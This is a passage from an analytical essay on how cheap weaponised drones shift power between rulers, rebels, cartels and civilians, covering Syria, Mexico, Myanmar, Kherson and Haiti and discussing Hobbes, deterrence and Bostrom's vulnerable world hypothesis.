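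In an earlier attack, on 5 October 2023, drones bombed a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, minutes after the defence minister had left. The health ministry counted 89 dead, including relatives of the cadets. Nobody claimed the attack, but the government blamed "terrorist" groups, and Syrian and Russian forces bombed rebel-held Idlib for weeks. They killed dozens of people, and about 120,000 fled. Assad's government could punish people living in rebel territory without knowing who had sent the drones.

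After Assad fell, Ahmed al-Sharaa became president. He led HTS, the best-organised of Assad's armed opponents. Fighting then broke out between the new government's forces and members of the Alawite and Druze minorities. The Lowy Institute reports 7,692 conflict deaths in Syria over about a year, mostly because of the instability that followed Assad's removal. The people with the least protection under Assad still had little under the new government.

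### Mexico

Mexico's cartels use drones to take territory from one another, frighten villagers, and keep soldiers and police away, but they do not want to replace the government.

*Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counts 221 attacks, 27 of them fatal, with 77 people killed. Mexico had around 30,000 murders a year for most of that period, so drones account for a tiny share of the killing. Kempkey and colleagues report many more attacks: 107 in 2021, more than twice as many in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. The lower count relies on public information, which is scarce in places that journalists cannot safely visit, and the higher one may count individual bombs.

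The cartels have mostly attacked civilians, rival groups and community defence forces, made up of villagers who armed themselves because the state did not protect them. These forces are about the closest Mexico comes to Hobbes's weak people joining together against a common danger, and drones have made their position worse. In March 2024 the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 drone attacks in 72 hours. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) says they were meant to intimidate civilians and force them to leave. Two estimates of the number of bombs, both from researchers at the same university centre, are more than 20 and more than 40.

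Attacks on the state are less common but seem to be increasing. A drone wounded two police officers in Michoacán in April 2021, and in August 2024 the army admitted for the first time that cartel drones had killed soldiers. In an October 2025 attack, three drones damaged vehicles at a state prosecutor's office in Baja California, according to the Texas broadcaster KEDT (2026). Forecast International's *From Ukraine to Jalisco How Mexican Cartels Weaponized the Skies* (2026) reports that cartels have also used drones to watch politicians.

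In 2024 Mexico introduced prison terms of 15 to 40 years for the criminal use of drones, according to *Mexico Logs 16 Armed-Drone Strikes on Army Across Five States*, published by the news aggregator Particle.news. Long sentences are unlikely to deter many attackers, because the authorities often don't know who they are. Doctor and colleagues could not link 136 of the 221 attacks to a particular group. The United States designated six Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations in 2025. In February 2026 Mexican special forces killed the leader of the Jalisco cartel, Nemesio Oseguera, known as El Mencho, even though his organisation had a trained team of drone operators and more attributed attacks than any other group.

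The cartels are more careful with the United States. A US government assessment, NCTC's *Use of UAS by FTO Designated Mexico Based Cartels*, reported no known cartel drone attack on American soil and judged that cartels would probably avoid anything that threatened their business across the border. They also know that US authorities would pursue them in a way that a village in Guerrero cannot.

### How the skills travel

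A group can order a drone online, but it also has to learn how to use the drone against an enemy who is trying to stop it. Kempkey and colleagues call this tacit knowledge and argue that wars spread it in ways that downloads cannot. They ask whether people who worry about AI and catastrophic risk pay too little attention to smaller wars. They find that skills leave a battlefield by two main routes: fighters travel to a war and learn there, or a state trains a group it supports.

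In the best-known but least certain example of the first route, Ukrainian counter-intelligence was reportedly investigating in 2025 whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. According to the paper, drone attacks in Mexico had grown long before those reports, so this training can't explain the growth. Fighters also teach one another within a single war. After two years of improvised attacks in Myanmar, members of the new militias took what they had learned to the Three Brotherhood Alliance, which had the money and men to use it on a larger scale.

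State sponsors have probably had more effect. Iran helped Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, and some of those groups now teach others. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, traces the spread of drone knowledge from the Middle East to jihadist groups in the Sahel. ADF Magazine reports that al-Shabaab and the Islamic State's Somali branch are working with the Houthis to develop drones, though both Somali groups have so far used them mostly for purposes other than attack. In Sudan, according to ACLED's analysis in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026), networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply drones to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army. The Emirates deny arming the group. The army gets its drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. The two sides' drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025.

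Commercial sellers supply almost everyone else. In a webinar summarised by Small Wars Journal, Austin Doctor said that cartels face fewer restrictions when they buy drone parts in ordinary shops than when they buy guns. Sales are difficult to control because a hobbyist and a cartel may place the same order. Still, China's cooperation with Myanmar's army shows that a determined exporter can at least make drones scarce and expensive.

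Online communities help buyers turn drones into weapons. Many of Myanmar's rebels were young people from the cities who learned from videos and downloaded manuals, then formed groups that trained others. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) lists open information and decentralised networks for sharing it among the reasons drones spread so fast there. Footage from Ukraine has a similar effect much further away. A Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), describes insurgents who have adopted methods familiar from that war.

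Kempkey and colleagues found that the skills spread this way so far are human ones. They saw no sign yet that armed groups were passing on AI capabilities, such as software that lets several drones coordinate an attack, but they expect these to spread by the same routes eventually. They think better skills will make attacks more likely to succeed but will not lead to many more attempts, because training does not give anyone a motive. That may be right about catastrophic terrorism, which is their subject, but it fits ordinary rebellion less well. People in Myanmar already hated the army, and seeing that a drone could hurt it helped persuade some of them to fight.

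### The organised and the weak

The groups that have gained most from drones were already organised. The Islamic State had a bureaucracy, HTS had a government, and the Three Brotherhood Alliance had decades of experience of war. More than half of the recorded insurgent drone attacks in Africa in 2025 came from two groups based in Mali, one of which, JNIM, is among the strongest jihadist organisations in the Sahel. Nate Allen of the Africa Center for Strategic Studies argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given non-state groups an advantage over African governments, though the advantage seems to go mainly to a few of those groups.

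Organisation matters even more once the enemy adapts. ACLED interviewed members of a small resistance group in Myanmar that lost seven drones to jammers and went back to fighting on the ground. The Kachin Independence Army, which is better funded and equipped, could cope with the same jammers. According to Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region*, the Arakan Army, a member of the Three Brotherhood Alliance, was using its own electronic equipment to bring down the junta's drones in September 2026. The Arakan Army was besieging an air-defence base, and some of the drones were carrying food to the soldiers inside.

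People who act alone have achieved very little with drones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Persistent threat of drone enabled lone actor terrorism* finds that most such plots have failed, although more people are trying. In October 2025 Belgian police uncovered one against the prime minister, Bart De Wever, before anyone could carry it out. Such plots may be harder to detect in time than to stop, and a single successful attack would change this assessment.

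The first year of Myanmar's uprising is the strongest evidence that drones help the weak in general. Groups that had barely existed a few months earlier, with hardly any guns and no foreign sponsor, used farm drones to hurt one of Asia's larger armies. But they had the support of much of the population, donors abroad, and older rebel armies that gave some of them weapons and training. Drones made these groups more dangerous, but they still depended on what Hobbes called confederacy and did not act as isolated individuals.

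Myanmar's resistance has also suffered from divided judgement and separation after a victory, two of the weaknesses Hobbes saw in confederacies. The new militias grew out of local revolts, and the opposition's National Unity Government never managed to combine them into larger units, so the army could fight them separately. By the end of 2024 the Three Brotherhood armies had taken nearly all of their home regions. They made no major push into central Myanmar, partly because China was pressing them to stop, and in January 2025 one of the three signed a ceasefire with the army.

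## Drones used against civilians and gangs: Kherson and Haiti

Governments also use cheap drones against people who have none. Russian crews attack civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and Haiti's government attacks the gangs that control much of its capital, also hitting people nearby. According to the concentration view, rulers with AI weapons no longer need many people who are willing to fire on others. People still fly the drones in both places, so these campaigns show how much that need can shrink even without autonomous weapons.

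### The attacks around Kherson

Russian troops occupied Kherson in March 2022 and withdrew across the Dnipro river that November. The river has been the front line there since. In July 2024 Russian drone crews on the left bank began regularly attacking civilians on the right bank, a practice that observers call a "human safari".

The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) is the fullest investigation of the drone attacks. Its investigators interviewed 226 people and examined more than 500 public videos, 247 of which they matched to a location, though some of this material concerns deportations, the report's other subject. The investigators found drone attacks on civilians along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River. Local authorities said that short-range drones had killed over 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 since July 2024.

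Pilots followed people on foot or in vehicles, sometimes over long distances. They also attacked houses, aid points, ambulances and fire engines, and kept drones over burning homes so that neighbours could not put out the fire. The commission inferred that the attacks were intentional because the pilots could see on camera whom they were about to hit, and there was no sign of soldiers nearby. It inferred a policy because many units used the same methods for over a year under one commander, Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. It concluded that the attacks were crimes against humanity, namely murder and the forcible transfer of a population.

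Russia denies intentionally targeting civilians, according to the news aggregator Particle News. It does not recognise the commission and did not answer its 35 written requests. The commission could not reach a conclusion about Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones attack civilians in occupied areas, because it had no access to those areas and feared for witnesses' safety. Such attacks may therefore be more common than UN figures suggest.

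The denial seems inconsistent with what Russian units publish. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, cites a drone unit near Kherson that told residents any vehicle in the danger zone was a "legitimate target". Under the laws of war, a warning does not make a civilian's car a military target.

### The argument that it is policy

The institute argues that such attacks are deliberate policy along the whole front. Its researchers counted 117 FPV strikes on civilian targets, mostly vehicles, in Ukrainian officials' posts from August to December 2025. Of these, 47 were in the Kharkiv region and 27 in Donetsk, but only one was in Kherson, where other evidence shows that such strikes are very common. The count therefore can't measure how often these attacks happen. But the strikes occurred in sectors under different Russian commands, so a few rogue units are unlikely to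 explain them.

The institute suggests several military purposes: cutting off towns near the front by attacking traffic, emptying settlements so that they are easier to enter, and giving pilots practice on moving targets. Emptying settlements fits Donetsk, where Russian troops are advancing, better than Kherson, where they would have to cross a wide river. Around Kherson, training and terror are probably more important.

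A ceasefire in the autumn of 2026 was a rough test of whether commanders control the attacks. It began on 27 October in Oleshky, a Russian-occupied city across the river from Kherson, and spread to the rest of the region. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) records no civilian casualties from attacks in the region during the ceasefire, although mines still hurt people. Casualties then rose again, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure 19 across Ukraine over past day* (2026). If pilots had been acting on their own, the attacks would probably not have stopped so completely.

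### Living under the drones

One woman told the commission that she no longer hung her laundry outside, because it would show that somebody lived there. Another hid her generator. An injured man from the settlement of Antonivka walked for about two hours, covered in blood, to a place where an ambulance could meet him. In July 2025 one repaired ambulance lasted 12 days before a drone hit it again.

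The attacks continued in 2026. RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* lists a mechanic cycling to work and a rubbish lorry among the recent targets, and drones constantly interrupted its reporters' interviews. In September a drone hit a minibus, killing one passenger and injuring 12 people, according to ZMINA's *Russian drone strike on minibus in Kherson kills one passenger* (2026).

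The village of Tiahynka had 2,031 inhabitants before the invasion. By this year only one man was left, and he cycled to a nearby village for his pension and food. *Russian forces kill last resident of Kherson Oblast village, local authorities say* (Nowakowsky, 2026) reports that Russian soldiers left him a handwritten note that said, "Grandpa, get out of here, or we'll kill you!" He left, came back two days later, and apparently died when Russian forces shelled his house. Drones were only part of what emptied such villages.

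Casualty estimates vary widely. ABC News' *'The basement saved me'* (2026) cites local officials who said in September that Russian attacks killed or injured around 20 people a day. That would be about 600 a month, more than five times the 111 casualties that UN monitors verified in the Kherson region in October. The monitors count only casualties they can confirm, and the ceasefire covered the last days of October. Both figures include casualties from artillery and bombs. Across Ukraine, the monitors attributed 68 deaths and 380 injuries in October to short-range drones, or 19% of all civilian casualties.

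### Haiti's task force

Haiti has had no elected president since gunmen killed Jovenel Moïse in 2021. In September 2023 rival gangs in the capital, Port-au-Prince, formed a federation called Viv Ansanm ("Live Together"). On 1 March 2025 the prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, announced a task force against the gangs, according to RNDDH (2025), a Haitian human rights organisation.

The task force combines some Haitian police with foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the security firm Blackwater. Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026), reported from Port-au-Prince, puts the contractors at almost 200. One of its sources says they are never seen around the city and spend most of their time in a hotel that no longer takes guests.

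Fils-Aimé hired them with Washington's approval, according to the Miami Herald's reporting in the Star-Telegram. The length of the contract is unclear. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* describes a one-year contract, while the Canada-Haiti Information Project's *Erik Prince’s Mercenaries Wage Deadly War on Haiti’s Poor*, which is openly hostile to the programme, says ten years. Ackerson's *Haiti’s Vectus Gamble* notes that Prince says Vectus will design and run a customs programme once Haiti is safer. The company would then help collect the government's revenue as well as supply much of its force.

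The programme's legal basis is weak. The task force works outside the oversight of the national police, according to Fortune (2025), and its mandate and membership are secret. The US State Department licensed Vectus to export its services, but an American licence does not make a killing in Haiti lawful. *Haiti* (2026), by BINUH, the UN office in the country, applies human rights law to the state and anyone acting for it. Under that law, police may deliberately kill only when there is no other way to protect life. The laws of war would allow more, since they let soldiers attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

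In September 2025 the task force used a drone to attack a gang leader's birthday party in the Simon Pelé district. It missed him and killed several children. Even if the strike had hit him, attacking a man at a party would be hard to justify as policing. According to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026), the UN office had no information about any investigation into the drone casualties.

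### Whom the drones killed

Human Rights Watch collected figures from several sources, which HaitiLibre's *Kamikaze drones are not sparing the population* reports. Later UN counts mostly combine drone attacks with ordinary police operations:

| Period | Operations | Killed or injured | People outside the gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 – January 2026 | 141 drone operations | 1,243 killed, 738 injured | At least 60 killed, 49 injured |
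| April – June 2026 | All security operations | Over 800 | At least 95, nine of them hit in drone operations |
| July – September 2026 | All security operations | 514 killed, 235 injured | – |

The Haiti count in the first row has more dead than injured, which is odd because explosions usually injure more people than they kill. Around the Dnipro, drones injured about ten civilians for each one they killed. Wounded gang members in Haiti may avoid hospitals, or someone may have exaggerated the deaths.

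The civilian share is even less certain. Only about 5% of the recorded dead could be identified as non-members, but the gangs live in crowded districts, and people reporting deaths may assume that the young men killed were members. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

An official named Gorkowski defended the Vectus operations as "more and more discriminant", according to Common Dreams. The figures partly support this. Human Rights Watch's minimum figure averages about 30 civilians killed or injured per quarter, compared with nine in the second quarter of 2026, though six of those nine were children.

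The government also had few good alternatives. Gangs caused 55% of all deaths and injuries in that quarter, and at least 796 people were victims of gang-related rape. When Il Post asked a clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years whether the drones also did some good, he spread his arms in resignation and nodded.

Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs themselves made significant use of drones, IntelliNews reports. This is surprising, because cartels and rebels elsewhere buy drones easily, and Haiti's gangs have the money and smuggling routes to do the same. They may lack trained pilots, or may find rifles enough to control unarmed neighbours. The gangs have taken revenge on easier targets. Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026) reports that they attacked residents they suspected of helping the security forces, and forced children to join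 the gangs.

### How many people it takes

Nobody has published the number of Russian drone pilots around Kherson, but it can be roughly estimated. The region's governor says that drones strike up to 6,500 times a week (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*), or about 930 times a day. If each crew has three people and launches five to ten drones a day, the attacks take about 300 to 600 people. Mechanics, drivers and lookouts would add to this, and many of the strikes may be on soldiers, but a small part of one army group can still keep a large population in fear.

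The figures for Haiti are smaller and better documented. Fewer than 200 contractors and some police killed about 1,200 people there in under eleven months. Haiti's national police force has about 15,000 officers.

The fewer people a ruler needs to crush an uprising, the more refusals he can withstand. Suppose he has 100,000 soldiers and needs 50,000 of them to do it without drones. He fails if more than half refuse. If 500 people can do the same work with drones, he fails only if more than 99.5% refuse, and he can select willing people in advance. Refusal by most soldiers would then no longer protect the people they would have had to shoot.

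People have been willing to carry out both campaigns. The Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson advertised for recruits to a drone unit under the slogan "Make Kherson's history already today!", and some pilots post videos of their attacks. The UN commission describes no pilot who refused, though a refusal would leave little trace outside the Russian army. Seeing victims up close on camera has not stopped these pilots, though one might expect it to make killing harder.

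Haiti's government hired foreigners, who have no relatives in the districts they attack. But the contractors can leave if the money runs out, and the United States could withdraw the export licence. Fils-Aimé depends less on the consent of thousands of Haitian police officers and more on a company and a foreign government, either of which could end much of the programme with one decision. The concentration view is therefore weaker when the ruler does not own the machines.

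These cases also don't show what happens when soldiers change sides, which is the most dangerous thing they can do. Neither Russia nor Haiti has had to use its drone pilots against a mutiny in its own army. The 99,500 soldiers whom a dictator no longer needs still have weapons and know where the drone crews sleep. A few artillery crews could always kill many people by shelling a town, but a drone crew can also watch the town all day and pick out one cyclist.

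### Empty villages and streets that police cannot hold

Critics of the concentration view reply that killing people from the air does not make the survivors obey. Around Kherson, Russia has gained neither obedience nor land. Residents who flee go further into Ukrainian territory, and about 140,000 people remain, according to Mukhina. But if Russia's aim is to drive people out, it does not need them to obey, and it has largely succeeded in places such as Tiahynka.

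Haiti's government wants much more, including open roads and an election, and it needs people on the ground to get them. Drones have helped where police could follow. In September 2025 police retook a telecommunications tower above the capital, and the clergyman cited by Il Post credits drones with helping them capture a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, in the hills to the south. Gangs have also left several central districts. An anonymous security source in the campaign claimed that about half the gangs were abandoning their positions, according to Latin Times' *Trump Administration Weighs Drone Strikes on Mexican Cartels*, but that source has reason to exaggerate.

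The UN secretary-general was more cautious, reporting in July 2026 that the gains were "partial and fragile" and that operations had not significantly reduced the gangs' capacity for violence. Gangs were expanding in the Artibonite region and had moved into the south-east. On the night of 23 August they killed at least 47 people in Kenscoff, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, which questions whether Prince's company has brought Haitians any measurable improvement. The killing might have been worse without the drones, but it shows that drones do little to protect a town with too few police.

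Diego Da Rin of the International Crisis Group had warned of this in August 2025, telling Fortune that the government risked escalating the conflict without enough personnel to respond wherever the gangs struck back. The clergyman in Il Post made the same complaint more than a year later, saying there were too few soldiers and police to stay in the districts they had just taken.

The government is now trying to find those people. A class of 1,192 police officers graduated in May 2026, about six times the number of Vectus contractors, and Salvadoran troops arrived in late October with explosive drones of their own. Three of the soldiers have since died in an accident involving one of these drones. Reuters' *UN says kidnappings in Haiti’s capital rose in third quarter* (2026) reports that gangs still control much of the capital. Haiti had hoped to hold its first election in a decade in August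 2026, but the electoral council has moved the first round to July 2027.

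## Whether shared vulnerability brings restraint or disorder

Haiti's government can kill gang members from the air but cannot govern much of its own capital. A small group with drones might likewise kill a ruler without being able to put anything in his place.

Writers disagree about what would happen if weapons spread widely. Some expect exposed rulers to bargain with the people who could kill them. Others expect order to break down, because subjects would be as vulnerable to one another as the ruler is to them. Still others think frightened people would accept a stricter government that watches everybody. The least dramatic prediction is that politics would continue much as before but with more deaths, because the weak would gain the power to harm but not the power to govern.

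### Why Hobbes's equals strike first

Hobbes gives a reason to doubt that equal danger makes people behave well. A man who kills his neighbour in the night no longer has to fear attack or retaliation from him, but if he waits, the neighbour could kill him first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) uses the phrase "safe first strike" for a nuclear version of this. If the side that attacked first would survive almost unharmed, fear alone could start a war that neither side wanted.

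A ruler and a hidden drone crew each have reason to strike first. The crew can attack only until the police find it, and the ruler is safest if he arrests everyone who might belong to it before it acts. If drones restored the rough equality Hobbes described, in which even the weakest can kill the strongest, they would also bring back this incentive to strike first, which he thought government had removed.

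Supporters of the change can reply that removing an immunity only rulers had, inside a working state, is very different from creating a state of nature. Courts still enforce contracts, police still catch burglars, and most people have no particular reason to fear a neighbour's drone. The historical record partly supports this reply. Jones and Olken found that national leaders were much more likely to be assassinated in the 1910s than later, yet killing a leader rarely dissolved a state. The most damaging assassination of that decade, at Sarajevo in 1914, led to war between states rather than anarchy within one.

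*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses a related idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The paper argues that very capable AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, leaving it with a "despotic Leviathan" that controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups.

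On this view, rulers should be somewhat vulnerable, but drones are a poor way to keep them so because they can be used against anyone, not only tyrants. A drone can reach a judge, a tax inspector or a journalist far more easily than a president, and whoever sends it decides alone who deserves to die. A drone killing may also leave the victim's successor unsure what to change, whereas a parliament that dismisses a minister can tell the next one what it wants.

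### Four conditions for restraint

Equal danger sometimes restrains people. The United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other, and neither did. In 1945, Orwell suspected that the great powers would tacitly agree never to use atomic bombs on one another. He feared they would threaten only people who could not retaliate. Restraint of this kind depends on four conditions.

Restraint depends on each side knowing who attacked it. A government that doesn't know may punish the wrong people, as Assad's forces did when they bombed rebel-held Idlib after the unclaimed attack in Homs. People who expect to be bombed whether or not they attack have less reason to hold back.

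Restraint also requires both sides to have something to lose. Mexico's cartels seem to avoid attacking the United States partly because they have a business to protect. A government has much less to threaten an exile with, and it has no threat to make against a man who expects to die.

Shared vulnerability can bring restraint only if each side is able to hold fire. Bostrom recounts that until the mid-1960s American war plans leaned towards attacking first in a crisis. Missile submarines then made it safer to wait, because an enemy had little hope of finding them all. Drones are also easy to hide, but the people plotting to use them are not, and the longer they wait, the more time an informer or a worried parent has to call the police. Leaders must also be able to make their own fighters hold fire. Russian commanders apparently could stop the drone attacks around Kherson during the ceasefire,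 but no single leader could promise the same for the hundreds of resistance groups in Myanmar.

Finally, the weapon's holders must be few enough to watch and negotiate with. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists arrangements that governments built around nuclear weapons, including alliances, early-warning systems, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so diplomats know whom to negotiate with. By contrast, ACLED counted 469 armed groups that had used drones as weapons in five years.

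| Condition | Nuclear-armed states | States with long-range drones | A ruler and a hidden group with drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing who attacked | Almost always | Usually | Often not |
| Something to lose | Both sides | Both sides | The ruler, and sometimes the group |
| Able to hold fire | Yes, if some weapons would survive an attack | Mostly | Only until the police find the group |
| Few holders | Nine | Perhaps dozens | Possibly thousands |

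Cheap drones thus meet most of the conditions for restraint when states hold them, but few when small groups do. Even between states, these conditions only make restraint possible. Iran and the United States each knew who the enemy was and had a great deal to lose, yet they were still fighting in November.

The Center for War/Peace Studies (2025) goes further and argues that cheap autonomous drones are undoing deterrence altogether. It says nuclear deterrence relied on certain retaliation, similar costs for both sides and arsenals that could survive an attack, and that drones now let the attacker dominate. This seems too sweeping. An army can scatter and hide thousands of small drones more easily than a few bombers, so it would probably have some left to retaliate with. In Ukraine, drones have mostly helped the side defending its ground.

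### The chance that somebody attacks

Suppose that N people hold a weapon and that each has a probability p of using it in a given year. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Holders | At least one attack in a year | At least one attack in ten years |
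|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

A million holders would carry out an average of one attack a year, but the chance of at least one attack in a given year is only 63%, because some years would have several attacks and others none.

Sotos (2017) uses the same formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* to estimate how long a civilisation might last once many of its members can destroy it. On the figures above, the average wait for the first attack is about a thousand years with a thousand holders and under two years with a million.

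*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) applies the reasoning to accidents. If 500 people could each set off a doomsday weapon, and each had a 1% chance per decade of doing so by mistake, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them did so within a decade. Good intentions would not prevent this, since even a careful pacifist can make a mistake.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that holders decide independently of one another. One attack may inspire others, so attacks may come in waves. Or a million holders might belong to a thousand disciplined groups, whose leaders each have a one-in-a-million chance of ordering an attack each year. The yearly chance of any attack would then fall to 0.1%, but an attack would involve a thousand people. The ten-year column also assumes that everyone decides afresh each year. If one person in a million is determined to attack and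 nobody else ever would, the same thousand holders are no more likely to produce an attack over ten years than over one.

One in a million is also only an illustration. If each of the tens of millions of Americans who own guns had that chance of trying to shoot the president in a given year, there would be dozens of attempts annually, but recently there has been about one. Most would-be assassins have to get close to the target and can expect to die or go to prison. A drone lowers that risk, so cheap drones could raise p as well as N.

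Guards change the chance that an attack succeeds. If drones killed their target in 7% of attempts, as bombs did in Jones and Olken's data, the chance of at least one successful attack per year among a million holders would be about 7%. Controls on sales can reduce the number of holders, and police can catch plotters before they act. But to make a million holders no more dangerous than a thousand, the police would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attackers. No police force comes close to that now, so writers who take the calculation seriously tend to discuss surveillance.

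### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and none has been black, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from ordinary materials. He thinks that among hundreds of millions of people, hundreds would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for extortion, through delusion or just to see what happened.

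Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one person in a million. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

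Punishment cannot deter people who accept it in advance. Bostrom also expects little from changing people's minds, because a new weapon might need a thousand willing attackers or only one. He suggests that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. The remaining option is to stop attacks before they happen. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officials can send police or a drone when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year and could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

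Bostrom names the dangers, including that such a system would help despots protect themselves from rebellion. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he adds that the system would take time to build, so a government that waited for a clear threat might start too late.

Cheap drones fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people. Stuart Russell's imagined attack, in which three people kill a million, would have to happen about 1,200 times to kill that many. Bostrom mentions swarms of killer drones only as something that might let one state safely strike another first. The case for watching everyone is therefore much weaker for drones than for an engineered disease, though a government worried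 about its leaders' safety might still use it.

Torres points out that most terrorists want something for a nation or a political cause, and ending the world would defeat their purpose. Killing a president could easily serve it, so many more people would probably use a drone on a ruler than would use a doomsday weapon. But because each drone attack does limited damage, halving the number of attackers would roughly halve the harm. Giving people fewer reasons to attack could therefore achieve a great deal against drones, even though Bostrom thinks it achieves little against the worst weapons.

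Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule produces many of the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The idea is plausible and fits into the formula, though a novel is not evidence of how common the effect is. If surveillance stopped nine attackers in ten but also made people ten times as likely to attack, nobody would be safer. Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. He also wants researchers to map future technologies and find the dangerous ones early, but it is too late to do that for drones.

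Other critics question the hypothesis itself. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that nobody has to take continued technological development for granted. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Myanmar's war gives Hanson's doubt some support, since drones made attacks much easier for small groups at first, but less so once the army had jammers.

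### Torres's dilemma

Gabriella Blum, a Harvard law professor, and Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution make a more moderate case for surveillance. They argue in *The Future of Violence* that governments lose legitimacy if they can no longer protect people, and must therefore expand their security efforts. According to Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People*, Blum is comfortable with surveillance within bounds if it protects her from "lots of Little Brothers with far less accountability than democratic government has". She and Wittes deny that people must give up liberty to be safe, and note that the least free countries are not the most secure.

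Torres sees a dilemma in such proposals. The spread of weapons gives the state a reason to police people more closely, but it also weakens the state's ability to do so. In Nautilus, Torres retells a scenario from Wittes and Blum's book in which a man in Nigeria tricks women and girls into downloading software that lets him spy on them, then blackmails them. The real case happened in California, where the FBI caught the man, and he went to prison for six years. He might have escaped if he had been in another country. A government that watches all its own citizens can still fail to reach an attacker abroad. People face anarchy if their government fails this way often enough, but they have to fear the government itself if it gains enough power to succeed.

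Torres suggests that a superintelligent machine could govern fairly, which would remove the worry about officials misusing what they learn, but calls the idea fantastical. The machine would be a Hobbesian sovereign that no one could murder, but its subjects would have no power over it, and anyone who secretly controlled it could rule without limit.

The dilemma looks less severe if a state does not have to stop every attack. Mexico has had a very high murder rate for years and still collects taxes and holds elections. Hobbes wanted a sovereign strong enough to free people from the constant expectation of violence, and a state can do that to varying degrees.

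Hammond (2023), in *AI and Leviathan*, predicts a similar choice between pervasive surveillance and institutional collapse. He compares the spread of AI to the role of the printing press in the English Civil War, which shaped Hobbes's thinking. Rulers may choose surveillance well before anyone attacks them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* describes how China's leaders studied the revolts in Tunis and Cairo and then invested more in monitoring the internet.

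A later essay in the series, *AI and Leviathan Part III*, describes a path between the two extremes. In this scenario, slow governments break up or shrink to a few basic functions, and private companies provide security, much as airports already work as small surveillance states that travellers choose to enter. People who could pay to enter the protected areas would be fairly safe, but those who could not would be much closer to Hobbes's state of nature. A well-guarded ruler would hardly share their danger.

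### Would a monopoly be safer?

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* considers whether very few people should have weapons that make attack much cheaper than defence, since such weapons might be too dangerous in many hands. The author works on limiting the spread of offensive AI capabilities, and mostly has engineered organisms and hostile superintelligence in mind, but also lists swarms of insect-sized autonomous weapons.

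The post argues that threats of mutual destruction work between a few parties but stop working as the number grows. A defender must prepare for every kind of attack because an attacker can put everything into whichever one the defender has neglected. The author therefore wants a central authority, in practice probably the United States and China, to keep such weapons from everyone else.

According to the author, most people might still live well under this monopoly. Advanced AI would make goods so cheap that even rulers who were only slightly generous could support everybody. If less generous rulers tried to get rid of the poor, the generous ones could threaten to retaliate with their own weapons, much as North Korea's bomb protects it from the United States.

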